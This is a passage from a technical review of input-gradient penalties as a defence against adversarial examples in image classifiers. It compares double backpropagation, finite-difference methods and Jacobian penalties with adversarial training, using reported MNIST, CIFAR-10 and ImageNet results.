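Penalising the input gradient can still train a ReLU network, because the network's slope depends on its weights. Take a single unit that computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x + b). When the unit is on, its slope is w₁w₂, and training can reduce that by shrinking either weight. Changing the bias b has no effect on the slope until the unit switches off, when the slope jumps to zero, and the derivative with respect to b does not reflect that jump. Etmann argues that these jumps do little harm in practice because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples, which smooths them out. He demonstrates this on a network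 with 13 hidden units fitted to a sine curve, which is weak evidence about large image classifiers.

### DataGrad and finite differences

The other way is to approximate the derivative along v by taking a short step. Ororbia and colleagues call their general objective DataGrad. It adds to the loss any number of penalties on input gradients, and they compute the derivative of each penalty in five steps:

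1. Backpropagate at the input x to get both the weight gradient and the input gradient g.
2. Write down the formula for the gradient of the penalty R.
3. Evaluate it at g to get v.
4. Form a shifted input x̂ = x + φv, where φ is a small constant.
5. Backpropagate at x̂, subtract the first weight gradient from the new one, and divide by φ.

Each update takes two forward and two backward passes, all of them ordinary ones that any training software can run.

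The logistic example shows how good the approximation is. With weights (3, −4) and input (2, 1), the margin is 2 and the L1 norm of the input gradient is 0.834. A small increase in the first weight changes this norm in two ways. It makes the weights larger, which adds 0.119 per unit of increase. It also raises the margin, which flattens the loss and subtracts 1.470 per unit. The exact derivative of the norm with respect to the first weight is therefore −1.351.

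| Step φ | Derivative of the penalty, first weight | Derivative of the penalty, second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1.351 | −0.854 |
| 0.01 | −1.383 | −0.882 |
| 0.1 | −1.685 | −1.164 |
| 0.5 | −1.976 | −2.214 |

With a step of 0.01, the estimate is within about 3% of the true value. With a step of 0.5, the shifted input is on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the estimated second derivative is more than twice the true value.

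Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, apply the finite difference to the loss itself:

$$\|\nabla_xL\|_2^2\;\approx\;\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Here d is the input gradient scaled to length 1, and h is the step size, which they set to 0.01. They treat d as a constant when they differentiate with respect to the weights. The result is again a difference between two weight gradients, so this is close to Ororbia and colleagues' method. The main difference is that d is scaled, which keeps the step short even where the input gradient is large.

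Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-10, training took 2.1 hours without a defence, 5.2 with the penalty, and 10.8 to 12.1 with seven-step PGD adversarial training. On ImageNet, using four consumer graphics cards, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33. They describe this as only 50% more time, but their figures give an increase of 61% to 67%. They did not train a PGD model for comparison on ImageNet because it would have taken too long.

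### Training on perturbed inputs as a special case

The finite-difference formula makes it easy to compare the penalty with adversarial training. Give the ordinary loss a weight of λ₀ and a single penalty a weight of λ₁. After collecting terms, Ororbia and colleagues' update follows the direction

$$\left(\lambda_0-\frac{\lambda_1}{\varphi}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}(x)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{\varphi}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}(\hat{x})$$

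This is a weighted mixture of training on the clean input and on the perturbed one. If λ₀ is 1 and λ₁ equals φ, the clean part disappears. With the L1 penalty, the defender then trains only on FGSM images with a budget of φ, and the matching objective is the first-order estimate, the loss plus φ times the L1 norm of the gradient.

Lyu and colleagues trained on shifted inputs, which they regarded as only an approximate way to minimise their penalised objective. Ororbia and colleagues answer that this does optimise a DataGrad objective, with λ₀ and λ₁ chosen to remove the clean term. The mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used also fits, since equal weights on clean and FGSM images with a budget of 0.25 correspond to an L1 penalty with a strength of 0.125. In each case, the defender computes the perturbed image and then ignores its dependence on the weights, as the finite-difference formula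 requires.

The equivalence is exact only as φ shrinks to zero, though, and in practice training uses larger budgets. For the loss 4t(1 − t) from the earlier failed single-step defence, double backpropagation would penalise the slope of 4 at t = 0, while the finite difference over the whole step is 0.

Ororbia and colleagues' results on MNIST suggest that the step size φ is more than a numerical detail. They kept the strength of the L1 penalty at 0.01, tried several values of φ, and attacked with FGSM images transferred from an undefended network.

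| φ in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attack budget 0.05 | Accuracy, attack budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.36% | 88.03% | 55.16% |
| 0.05 | 98.62% | 95.16% | 85.78% |
| 0.1 | 98.83% | 97.44% | 94.27% |

The larger steps help a great deal. If the finite difference only computed a derivative, these rows should be nearly the same, or the larger steps slightly worse. Training at φ = 0.1 used perturbations as large as the strongest in the test, though they carried only a tenth of the weight in the update. I would therefore be wary of crediting results like these to the gradient penalty itself.

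### Which gradient, and which norm?

Several different penalties have similar names. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient. This is Drucker and Le Cun's penalty, except that the loss is cross-entropy (log loss) instead of squared error.

Squaring the gradient norm puts most of the pressure in training on images with steep gradients and very little on those where the gradient is already small. An unsquared norm applies the same pressure whatever the gradient's size. The first-order estimate gives the unsquared form because it assumes a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Finlay and Oberman get the squared form by allowing a perturbation δ of any size but subtracting ‖δ‖²/2c from the attacker's objective, where c is a constant. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation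 raises this objective by c/2 times the squared dual norm of the gradient. They therefore use the squared L1 norm against maximum-norm attacks and the squared L2 norm against L2 attacks.

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) point out in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* that, with a squared-error loss, penalising the loss gradient has little effect on examples the network already classifies well, because the gradient contains the prediction error as a factor. They suggest that another loss might avoid the problem, but cross-entropy has it too. In the logistic example, tripling both weights raises the margin from 2 to 6 and reduces the L1 norm of the loss gradient from 0.834 to 0.052, but every prediction stays the same and the attacker still needs a budget of 0.286 to cross the boundary.

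One could penalise the input gradients of the outputs instead of those of the loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. This is close to the penalty Gu and Rigazio wanted. Jakubovitz and Giryes also applied their penalty one or two layers before the output, but robustness was generally worse.

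Ross and Doshi-Velez describe another variant, which they call certainty sensitivity. They replace the correct label with a uniform one that gives every class the same probability, and penalise the gradient of the cross-entropy against that. For a softmax network with logits f_k, predicted probabilities p_k and target probabilities q_k, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_xL=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\nabla_x f_k$$

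For a confident and correct prediction, p − q is close to zero when the target is the true label but large when the target is uniform, so a uniform target keeps the penalty active. However, the penalty with a uniform target fades as the predicted probabilities become more even. With two classes, an image exactly on the decision boundary has a probability of one half for each class, so its penalty is zero however steeply the scores change with the input. This is odd for a defence, since images near the boundary are the easiest to attack.

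The table compares four of these penalties. The multiplication counts come from Etmann's formulas for an 18-layer ReLU network with ten classes, where ordinary training takes 35 multiplications. The other columns show the size of each penalty in the logistic example, before and after tripling the weights.

| Penalty | Multiplications per update | Original weights | Tripled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
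| Loss gradient, L1 norm | 71 | 0.834 | 0.052 |
| Loss gradient, squared L2 norm | 71 | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| Uniform-label gradient, squared L2 norm | 88 | 3.63 | 55.7 |
| Jacobian of the logits, squared Frobenius norm | 395 | 25 | 225 |

The uniform-label penalty takes slightly more computation because the defender can't reuse the backward pass of the ordinary loss. The Jacobian penalty takes much more, since it needs a separate gradient for each class. With 100 classes it would take 3,635 multiplications, about a hundred times as many as ordinary training. With ReLUs, the logits are linear in the input inside a region where no unit switches, so double backpropagation doesn't need its fourth pass, which saves nearly a third of the work.

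Jakubovitz and Giryes write that their method adds only one backpropagation step per update. This seems inconsistent with their own remark that the penalty needs one gradient per class, and with Etmann's count. They limit the total computation by applying the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training.

They also claim an advantage over Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty, which compares every pair of classes: 45 pairs for ten classes and 4,950 for a hundred. But the pairs need no extra backpropagation. If g_k is the gradient of the score for class k, and there are K classes, then

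$$\sum_{j,k}\|g_j-g_k\|_2^2=2K\sum_k\|g_k\|_2^2-2\Big\|\sum_k g_k\Big\|_2^2$$

The K gradients are all that is needed to compute either penalty. The only real difference is the last term, which removes the penalty on changes that raise or lower all the scores together.

Seck and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in the Jacobian, which suits a maximum-norm attacker. This has the same problem of heavy computation, and they ran short of time when they combined it with adversarial training, so they summed the gradients of the outputs before taking absolute values. That needs only one backward pass, but gradients with opposite signs cancel. If the outputs are probabilities, which always sum to 1, the summed gradient is zero for any network and the penalty has no effect. They don't specify whether their outputs were probabilities or logits.

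### What the exact derivative leaves approximate

A direct penalty fixes the fault in the layer-wise approach because it measures the sensitivity of the whole network at the actual training example. Double backpropagation computes the exact derivative of that sensitivity, apart from the jumps in ReLU networks, and takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. The accuracy lost by penalising layers separately should therefore be recovered, although making the function flatter may still reduce accuracy somewhat.

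The defender's derivative is exact, but the quantity being differentiated is still an estimate. In the logistic example, extrapolating linearly from the slope at the input puts the decision boundary at a budget of 0.679, more than twice the true 0.286. A more accurate derivative of that slope would not bring the two figures closer together. Seck and colleagues quote a similar objection from the paper that introduced defensive distillation, that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near the training examples.

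Lyu and colleagues approximate the next term in the expansion as (ε²/2)‖g‖₂² for an L2 budget of ε. If this were accurate, a small gradient would also mean a small curvature. But they use the Gauss-Newton approximation, which ignores the curvature of the network's own outputs. The omission is serious even in logistic regression. At a margin of 2, the true second-order term is 7.4 times as large as their formula gives, and the ratio grows exponentially with the margin.

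Finite differences may have a small advantage here. Finlay and Oberman note that L(x + hd) includes some of the curvature along d, so their penalty also discourages the loss from bending upwards. The effect can't extend far from x, because for maximum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 their step moves each pixel by only 0.00018 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack limited to 8/255 can move it by 0.031, about 170 times as much.

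They also prove that the squared penalty can bound the worst case from above, provided the curvature is limited. If the loss is smooth and its second derivative never exceeds C, the penalty λ/2 times the squared dual norm is large enough when

$$\lambda=\frac{c}{1-cC},\qquad c<\frac1C$$

where c is the constant in the attacker's cost. In practice, Finlay and Oberman don't compute C. They choose λ directly and let it absorb the curvature. But C depends on the weights, which change throughout training, and an exact penalty on the gradient at the training examples does nothing to keep C below the value that the chosen λ allows.

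## How robust are networks trained with an input-gradient penalty?

The best evidence for the input-gradient penalty comes from ImageNet experiments in 2024. Under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, the most robust network trained with the penalty kept 52.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The network trained with the penalty had smooth activation functions, and ReLU networks have done worse. Most of the earlier experiments used attacks too weak to show how robust the networks were.

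### Transferred attacks and human judges

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with no defence, with defensive distillation, and with training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images at a budget of 0.3. They then attacked each network with FGSM images built on each of the four networks.

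Networks trained with the penalty were generally the most robust to large perturbations built on the other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size it had trained on. But the penalised networks looked vulnerable to FGSM images built from their own gradients, and those images also fooled all the other networks. Resistance to transferred attacks therefore depends on which network the attacker copies. An attacker who trains a substitute with the same penalty can build images that transfer to the defended network.

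Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that some of these images had come to resemble another digit, which would make the network's answer less of a mistake. They asked 11 people to label altered images that had fooled an undefended, a distilled or a penalised network. The attack on MNIST changed a few pixels at a time, and the one on SVHN took many small steps towards a chosen wrong label.

| Judgement of the altered image | Penalised network | Undefended network | Distilled network |
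|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, person chose the attacker's label | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, person chose the attacker's label | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| MNIST, mistake reasonable | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| SVHN, mistake reasonable | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the attacker's label plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit. The penalised network does best in every row, but each person saw only ten images per network, so each percentage is based on about 55 judgements. The p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and undefended networks were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. On MNIST, people still preferred a different label for five-sixths of the images that fooled the penalised network. The study also left out adversarially trained networks and used the uniform-label version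 of the penalty rather than the one in the main experiments.

### DeepFool and one-step attacks

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their Jacobian penalty mainly with DeepFool. Distances are again relative to the length of the image.

| Training | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, DeepFool distance | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
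| Adversarial | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10, while the loss-gradient penalty raised it by only 18%. This would be expected if the loss gradient shrinks on examples that the network already classifies confidently. Adversarial training was a weak baseline in this comparison, since it hardly changed the CIFAR-10 distance.

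Shrinking the Jacobian does not increase the DeepFool distance proportionally. On MNIST, the penalty cut the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm by a factor of 4.4, from 0.140 to 0.0315, but increased the distance by a factor of only 1.7. To first order, the distance is the gap between two classes' scores divided by the size of the difference between their gradients. The penalty must therefore have shrunk the gaps as well, and much of the reduction in the Jacobian probably came from scaling down all the scores, which does not change the distance.

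Jakubovitz and Giryes also report that the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy than the other defences under FGSM, but they didn't test PGD. Under an attack that changes one pixel at a time, the Jacobian penalty did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST.

Seck and colleagues got much less encouraging results from a similar penalty on MNIST. They attacked three ReLU networks with white-box FGSM at a budget of 0.3 and repeated each experiment ten times.

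| Network | Clean accuracy, strongest penalty | Accuracy under FGSM, weakest penalty (λ = 0.1) | Accuracy under FGSM, strongest penalty (λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, three convolutional | 99.37% | 22.6% | 45.1% |
| Four layers, two convolutional | 98.99% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Four layers, fully connected | 98.63% | 13.7% | 29.9% |

Making the penalty 500 times stronger roughly doubled accuracy under FGSM, the weakest of the white-box attacks, and hardly affected clean accuracy. But under attack, the network with the stronger penalty was still less accurate than random guessing. Seck and colleagues conclude that penalising input gradients only at the training points is ineffective against adversarial examples.

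They then combined the penalty with training on FGSM images. At a budget of 0.3, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 95.7% to 97.6% for the first network and from 95.5% to 96.6% for the third, but lowered it from 98.7% to 97.8% for the second. These figures are weak evidence of robustness, because the networks were trained and tested on the same one-step attack.

### Gradient size and image size

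In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) asked how well the size of a network's input gradient explains its vulnerability. They trained convolutional ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or seven-step PGD training, each at many strengths. When they plotted vulnerability against the average L1 norm of the gradient, networks from all these methods fell on almost the same curve. Gradient penalties and PGD training also gave about the same trade-off between vulnerability and clean accuracy. Penalising the L1 or the L2 norm made little difference, since the two norms rose and fell together.

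The perturbations were probably very small, so this agreement is weaker support for the penalty than it looks. In related experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, clean accuracy began to fall at a PGD training budget of about 0.0005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is an eighth of one brightness level and about a sixtieth of the usual 8/255. The loss should be nearly linear over such a short distance, so penalising the slope and searching for the worst point should produce similar networks. The agreement doesn't show that they would do so at 8/255.

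Their other main finding is that larger images make the problem worse. When a network with d inputs starts training, its random weights are typically scaled so that each entry of the input gradient has a size of about 1/√d. The L1 norm adds up d such entries:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1 \;\approx\; d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\;=\;\sqrt d$$

An ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. At the same maximum-norm budget, the first-order damage should therefore be about seven times as large.

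The proof covers only untrained networks. To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images up to 256 pixels wide by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient norm still grew with √d and vulnerability increased. Stronger PGD training weakened this dependence on image size and eventually removed it. A good result on MNIST or CIFAR-10 therefore does not guarantee that a defence will work on larger photographs.

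They also noticed that, as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. This is a problem for any penalty that acts only at training points, and it may help explain Seck and colleagues' poor results. Stopping training early reduced the damage.

### A wider set of attacks on ReLU networks

Finlay and Oberman used a much better test than the earlier studies. They attacked each of 1,000 images with PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient-free attack and another that does not rely on local gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but one of the other attacks found a smaller one for a significant share. The table converts their CIFAR-10 error rates to accuracies. The networks used ReLUs, and the penalty is the squared L1 norm of the loss gradient.

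| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| PGD, 7 steps, budget 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| PGD, 7 steps, budget 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

The penalty makes networks much more robust, and the gradient-free attack makes it less likely that this result is due to gradient masking. But Finlay and Oberman are too generous to the penalty when they put adversarial training's advantage at about 5 points for both budgets. At 8/255, the best PGD-trained network is 12.7 points ahead. The network trained on PGD with a budget of 2/255 also beats the stronger penalty in all three columns, although with only 1,000 images, its 1.7-point lead at 2/255 could be chance. The penalty's main advantage is that training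 takes less than half as long as adversarial training.

They do report one win over adversarial training. Against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, successful perturbations averaged 0.81 in length for a network with a strong L2 penalty and 0.74 for the better PGD network. But the comparison was biased in the penalty's favour, because the PGD network had trained against maximum-norm attacks and its clean accuracy was 4 points higher.

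They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L2 penalty in 33 hours and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. With the stronger penalty, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%, while accuracy under a maximum-norm attack of 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 4.1%, even on this lenient measure. The average size of a successful L2 perturbation grew from 0.55 to 1.75. The result shows that the penalty can be used on large images, but they had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with, so it does not show that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training at that scale.

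### Smooth activations on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison. They used a Swin Transformer, a recent type of image classifier that divides a picture into patches and combines information between neighbouring ones. Starting from a network that someone had already trained on clean images, they trained for 100 more epochs with the objective

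$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where ε is 4/255, adjusted for the way the network rescales its inputs. The first-order estimate would give the two terms equal weight, so this penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the estimate implies. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed it by double backpropagation, which Finlay and Oberman had considered unsuitable for large networks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

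| Training of the Swin Transformer | Clean accuracy | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on clean images | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD, 3 steps, budget 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained without perturbed images, yet it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and was half a point more accurate on clean images. The gap in robust accuracy between the two methods grows with the perturbation budget, as one would expect when training controls only the slope at the image itself, but it stayed below 10 points under PGD with 100 steps at budgets up to 32/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255 if it had used those smaller budgets during training.

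A training batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with three-step PGD and 0.75 with ordinary training. Training with the penalty takes 37% less time than three-step PGD training, but about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. The saving would be larger compared with seven-step PGD training.

The robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the iterations of its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. A PGD attack using the network's own gradients reduced accuracy to 54%, while PGD images transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 63.6%. Access to the network's gradients therefore made the attack stronger, the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues found after single-step training.

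Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained the Swin Transformer on FGSM images with random starts. Its robustness collapsed, and at epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% against FGSM but below 10% against PGD with 100 steps. The penalised network did not collapse in this way during 100 epochs of training.

To find out why the penalty worked so much better than in earlier studies, the researchers trained versions of an older convolutional network, ResNet-50, that differed only in their activation function. They used the same training recipe for all the networks, apart from the defence.

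| ResNet-50 activation | Penalty, clean accuracy | Penalty, AutoAttack at 4/255 | PGD, clean accuracy | PGD, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

GELU and SiLU are activation functions that resemble ReLU but bend gradually near zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but by only 1 point under adversarial training. With either smooth function, the penalised ResNet-50 reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of its PGD-trained counterpart, the same share as the Swin Transformer. The transformer design raises robustness under both methods, but it doesn't seem necessary for the penalty to work well.

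The derivative of the penalty suggests why smoothness helps. With ReLUs, this derivative omits the jump in slope when a unit switches on or off. The slope of a SiLU rises steadily, from 0.07 at an input of −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.93 at 1, so the derivative reflects how changing a unit's bias would alter the gradient. The ResNet-50 results suggest that, at least for strong penalties, Etmann was too optimistic in expecting the jumps in ReLU networks to be mostly harmless in practice. These results are much stronger evidence than his small example.

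The penalty may still work with ReLUs. The ResNet-50 comparison used a single penalty strength, at which the ReLU network could hardly classify clean images. A weaker penalty might have left it more accurate on both clean and adversarial images, as it did for Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a very low learning rate at the start. Without these, even smooth networks collapsed under a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training, so the training procedure may have caused some of the earlier failures.

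They also tried a version of the penalty that ignored the size of the gradient and rewarded gradients of the class scores for being concentrated on the edges of objects in the image. Ordinary networks tend to have larger gradients in flat regions. The Swin Transformer trained this way had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. This robustness is surprising because, to first order, an attacker's gain depends on the size of the gradient, not its location. The training may have made the gradients smaller as a side effect. Two close variants gave no robustness, so the benefit depends on details that nobody has fully explained.

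In another experiment, they started from the PGD-trained network and applied the gradient penalty to adversarially perturbed images. One epoch of this raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 76.6%. The penalty therefore adds very little to adversarial training, although applying it to clean images alone achieves most of the same robustness.

### How it compares with adversarial training now

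The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable to the penalty than they first appear, because it was compared with a weak PGD baseline. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a small residual network for 300 epochs with each method and tested it at a budget of 8/255. The penalty gave 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while three-step PGD training gave 69.81% and 42.05%. They stress the penalty's 8-point lead in clean accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, however, PGD training with averaged weights beat the penalty's figures by nearly 5 points on clean images and 11 points under AutoAttack at the same budget.

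Single-step methods are also alternatives to the penalty, and one of them, NuAT, nearly matched that PGD network. With the adaptive method of Mehouachi and Jabari, without its later additions, a larger network had 79.81% clean accuracy and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Differences in network and schedule make these comparisons rough, but they probably don't fully explain a gap of 11 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, there is currently no good reason to choose a plain gradient penalty for its robust accuracy.

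On ImageNet, networks trained with the penalty come closer to the best adversarially trained networks. The strongest network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared against was a larger Swin Transformer from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It had 78.53% clean accuracy and 59.56% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is 7 points above their best penalised network. About half of that gap may reflect size, since the larger adversarially trained transformer was 3.4 points more robust than the smaller one. These scores date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap to the strongest networks of 2025 and 2026 may be wider.

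No one seems to have independently tested these gradient-penalised networks with AutoAttack. It is still a standard test, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to study how activation functions affect robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their own networks unusually thoroughly, but their ImageNet result deserves replication because it contradicts years of weaker findings and comes from a single group. They have released their code and models, so this should be fairly easy.

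### Clean accuracy as the penalty grows

A stronger penalty usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and the trade-off worsens as the penalty grows. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised accuracy under attack at 2/255 by 45.9 points. Raising λ to 1 lowered clean accuracy by another 2.6 points and raised accuracy at 2/255 by only 6.5. This second increase was still worthwhile at 8/255, where it added 11.7 points, so the best penalty strength depends on the size of attack the defender wants to resist.

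For the Swin Transformer, strengthening the penalty beyond the settings Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues chose reduced clean accuracy more than it improved robust accuracy. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight of the ordinary loss from 0.8 to 0.6, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 0.9 points, to 52.48%, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. This was the most robust setting they tried, and it was still 3.6 points behind adversarial training.

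A weak penalty need not reduce clean accuracy. Jakubovitz and Giryes' CIFAR-10 network gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy, and Seck and colleagues saw almost no change on MNIST, though neither showed robustness to a strong attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as they strengthened the penalty, clean accuracy held steady over a wide range and then dropped rapidly. When the drop began, many of the perturbations that still fooled the network were too small for a person to see.

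## When does a small input gradient not mean robustness?

A network can have a small input gradient at every training image and still be easy to fool. It may be so confident that its loss is flat around the image, or the gradient may grow sharply a short distance away. An attacker may also change the image in a more effective direction than the one the penalty measured.

### Saturation

In the logistic example, the weights have an L2 norm of 5 and the margin is 2. As the comparison of penalties showed, tripling the weights shrinks the loss gradient but leaves the decision boundary where it was, 0.4 away in L2 distance. The reason is that the input gradient has length

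$$\|\nabla_xL\|_2=\frac{\|w\|_2}{1+e^{\text{margin}}}$$

and the exponential in the denominator soon outgrows the weights.

| Weights multiplied by | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Squared gradient norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 0.598 | 0.051 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.355 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.4 |

Tripling the weights cuts the squared penalty by a factor of about 260 and also lowers the ordinary loss, so it improves both parts of the training objective without making the model more robust. Shrinking the weights also reduces the penalty, but it raises the ordinary loss.

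Other training examples can stop the weights from growing. Larger weights reduce the input gradient only on correctly classified examples whose margin exceeds about 1.28, which corresponds to a probability of 78%. They increase it on the rest, including every misclassified example. Saturation is therefore most likely when a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly and confidently.

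Finlay and Oberman avoid the problem in their analysis by replacing the usual loss with the largest wrong output minus the correct output. This is negative when the network is right, and its size is then the correct class's lead. If the new loss has Lipschitz constant K, a successful perturbation must be at least as long as the lead divided by K. With raw scores as outputs, this minimum length is 2/5 before tripling and 6/15 after, so it stays at 0.4. A smaller gradient helps only if the lead doesn't shrink in proportion.

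Defensive distillation, the early defence that Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated, unintentionally relied on saturation. The defender trains one network on the true labels, then trains a second of the same design on the first one's predicted probabilities. During training, the defender divides the logits by a number called the temperature. The defender stops dividing at test time, so the logits grow by that factor. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a temperature of 50, which would raise the margin in the logistic example from 2 to 100.

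A tiny gradient doesn't stop FGSM, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The attack fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this usually happened with distilled networks on MNIST and notMNIST, so FGSM returned the images unchanged. But adversarial images made using other networks fooled the distilled networks at least as often as they fooled undefended ones.

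A targeted version of FGSM also worked. It lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, and a confident network has a very high loss for that label. In the logistic example, tripling the weights raises the length of the gradient for the wrong label from 4.4 to 15.0, while the gradient for the correct label almost disappears.

Finlay and Oberman use their bound to explain why distillation fails, but their explanation works only for very low temperatures. A very low temperature drives the bound to zero because the outputs jump abruptly between 0 and 1 and K becomes huge. They claim that a very high temperature does the same, because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal and so removes the lead, but K shrinks along with the lead. Dividing the margin in the logistic example by 10 gives a lead of 0.0997 and a K of 0.25, so the bound is 0.399, almost exactly the true distance.

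In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, networks trained with a gradient penalty, unlike distilled ones, gave the wrong classes small but non-zero probabilities and had gradients of similar size for the true label and a target label. The distilled networks had the largest average loss gradient because the gradient was very large on a minority of images, though it vanished on the rest. A penalty averaged over the training set would therefore have been high for them. Saturation can lower the penalty without making a network robust, but that doesn't seem to have happened in these small networks.

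### Curvature

The gradient at an image also says little about the loss further away if the gradient changes quickly. For a twice-differentiable loss, Taylor's theorem gives the exact correction to the linear formula:

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x+t\delta)\,\delta$$

where g is the input gradient, H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, and t is some number between 0 and 1. The middle term is at most ε times the dual norm of g, as in the first-order estimate. Let C be the largest value of vᵀHv for any step v of length 1, anywhere within the budget. The last term is then at most Cε²/2, so

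$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_{*}+\tfrac12C\varepsilon^2$$

In the logistic example, the loss curves most at the decision boundary, where its second derivative with respect to the margin is 1/4. A step of length 1 in the maximum norm changes the margin by at most 7, so C is at most 49/4 = 12.25. The table shows the result for this value alongside the earlier Lipschitz bound.

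| Budget ε | First-order estimate | True worst-case loss | Bound with curvature | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.272 | 0.827 |
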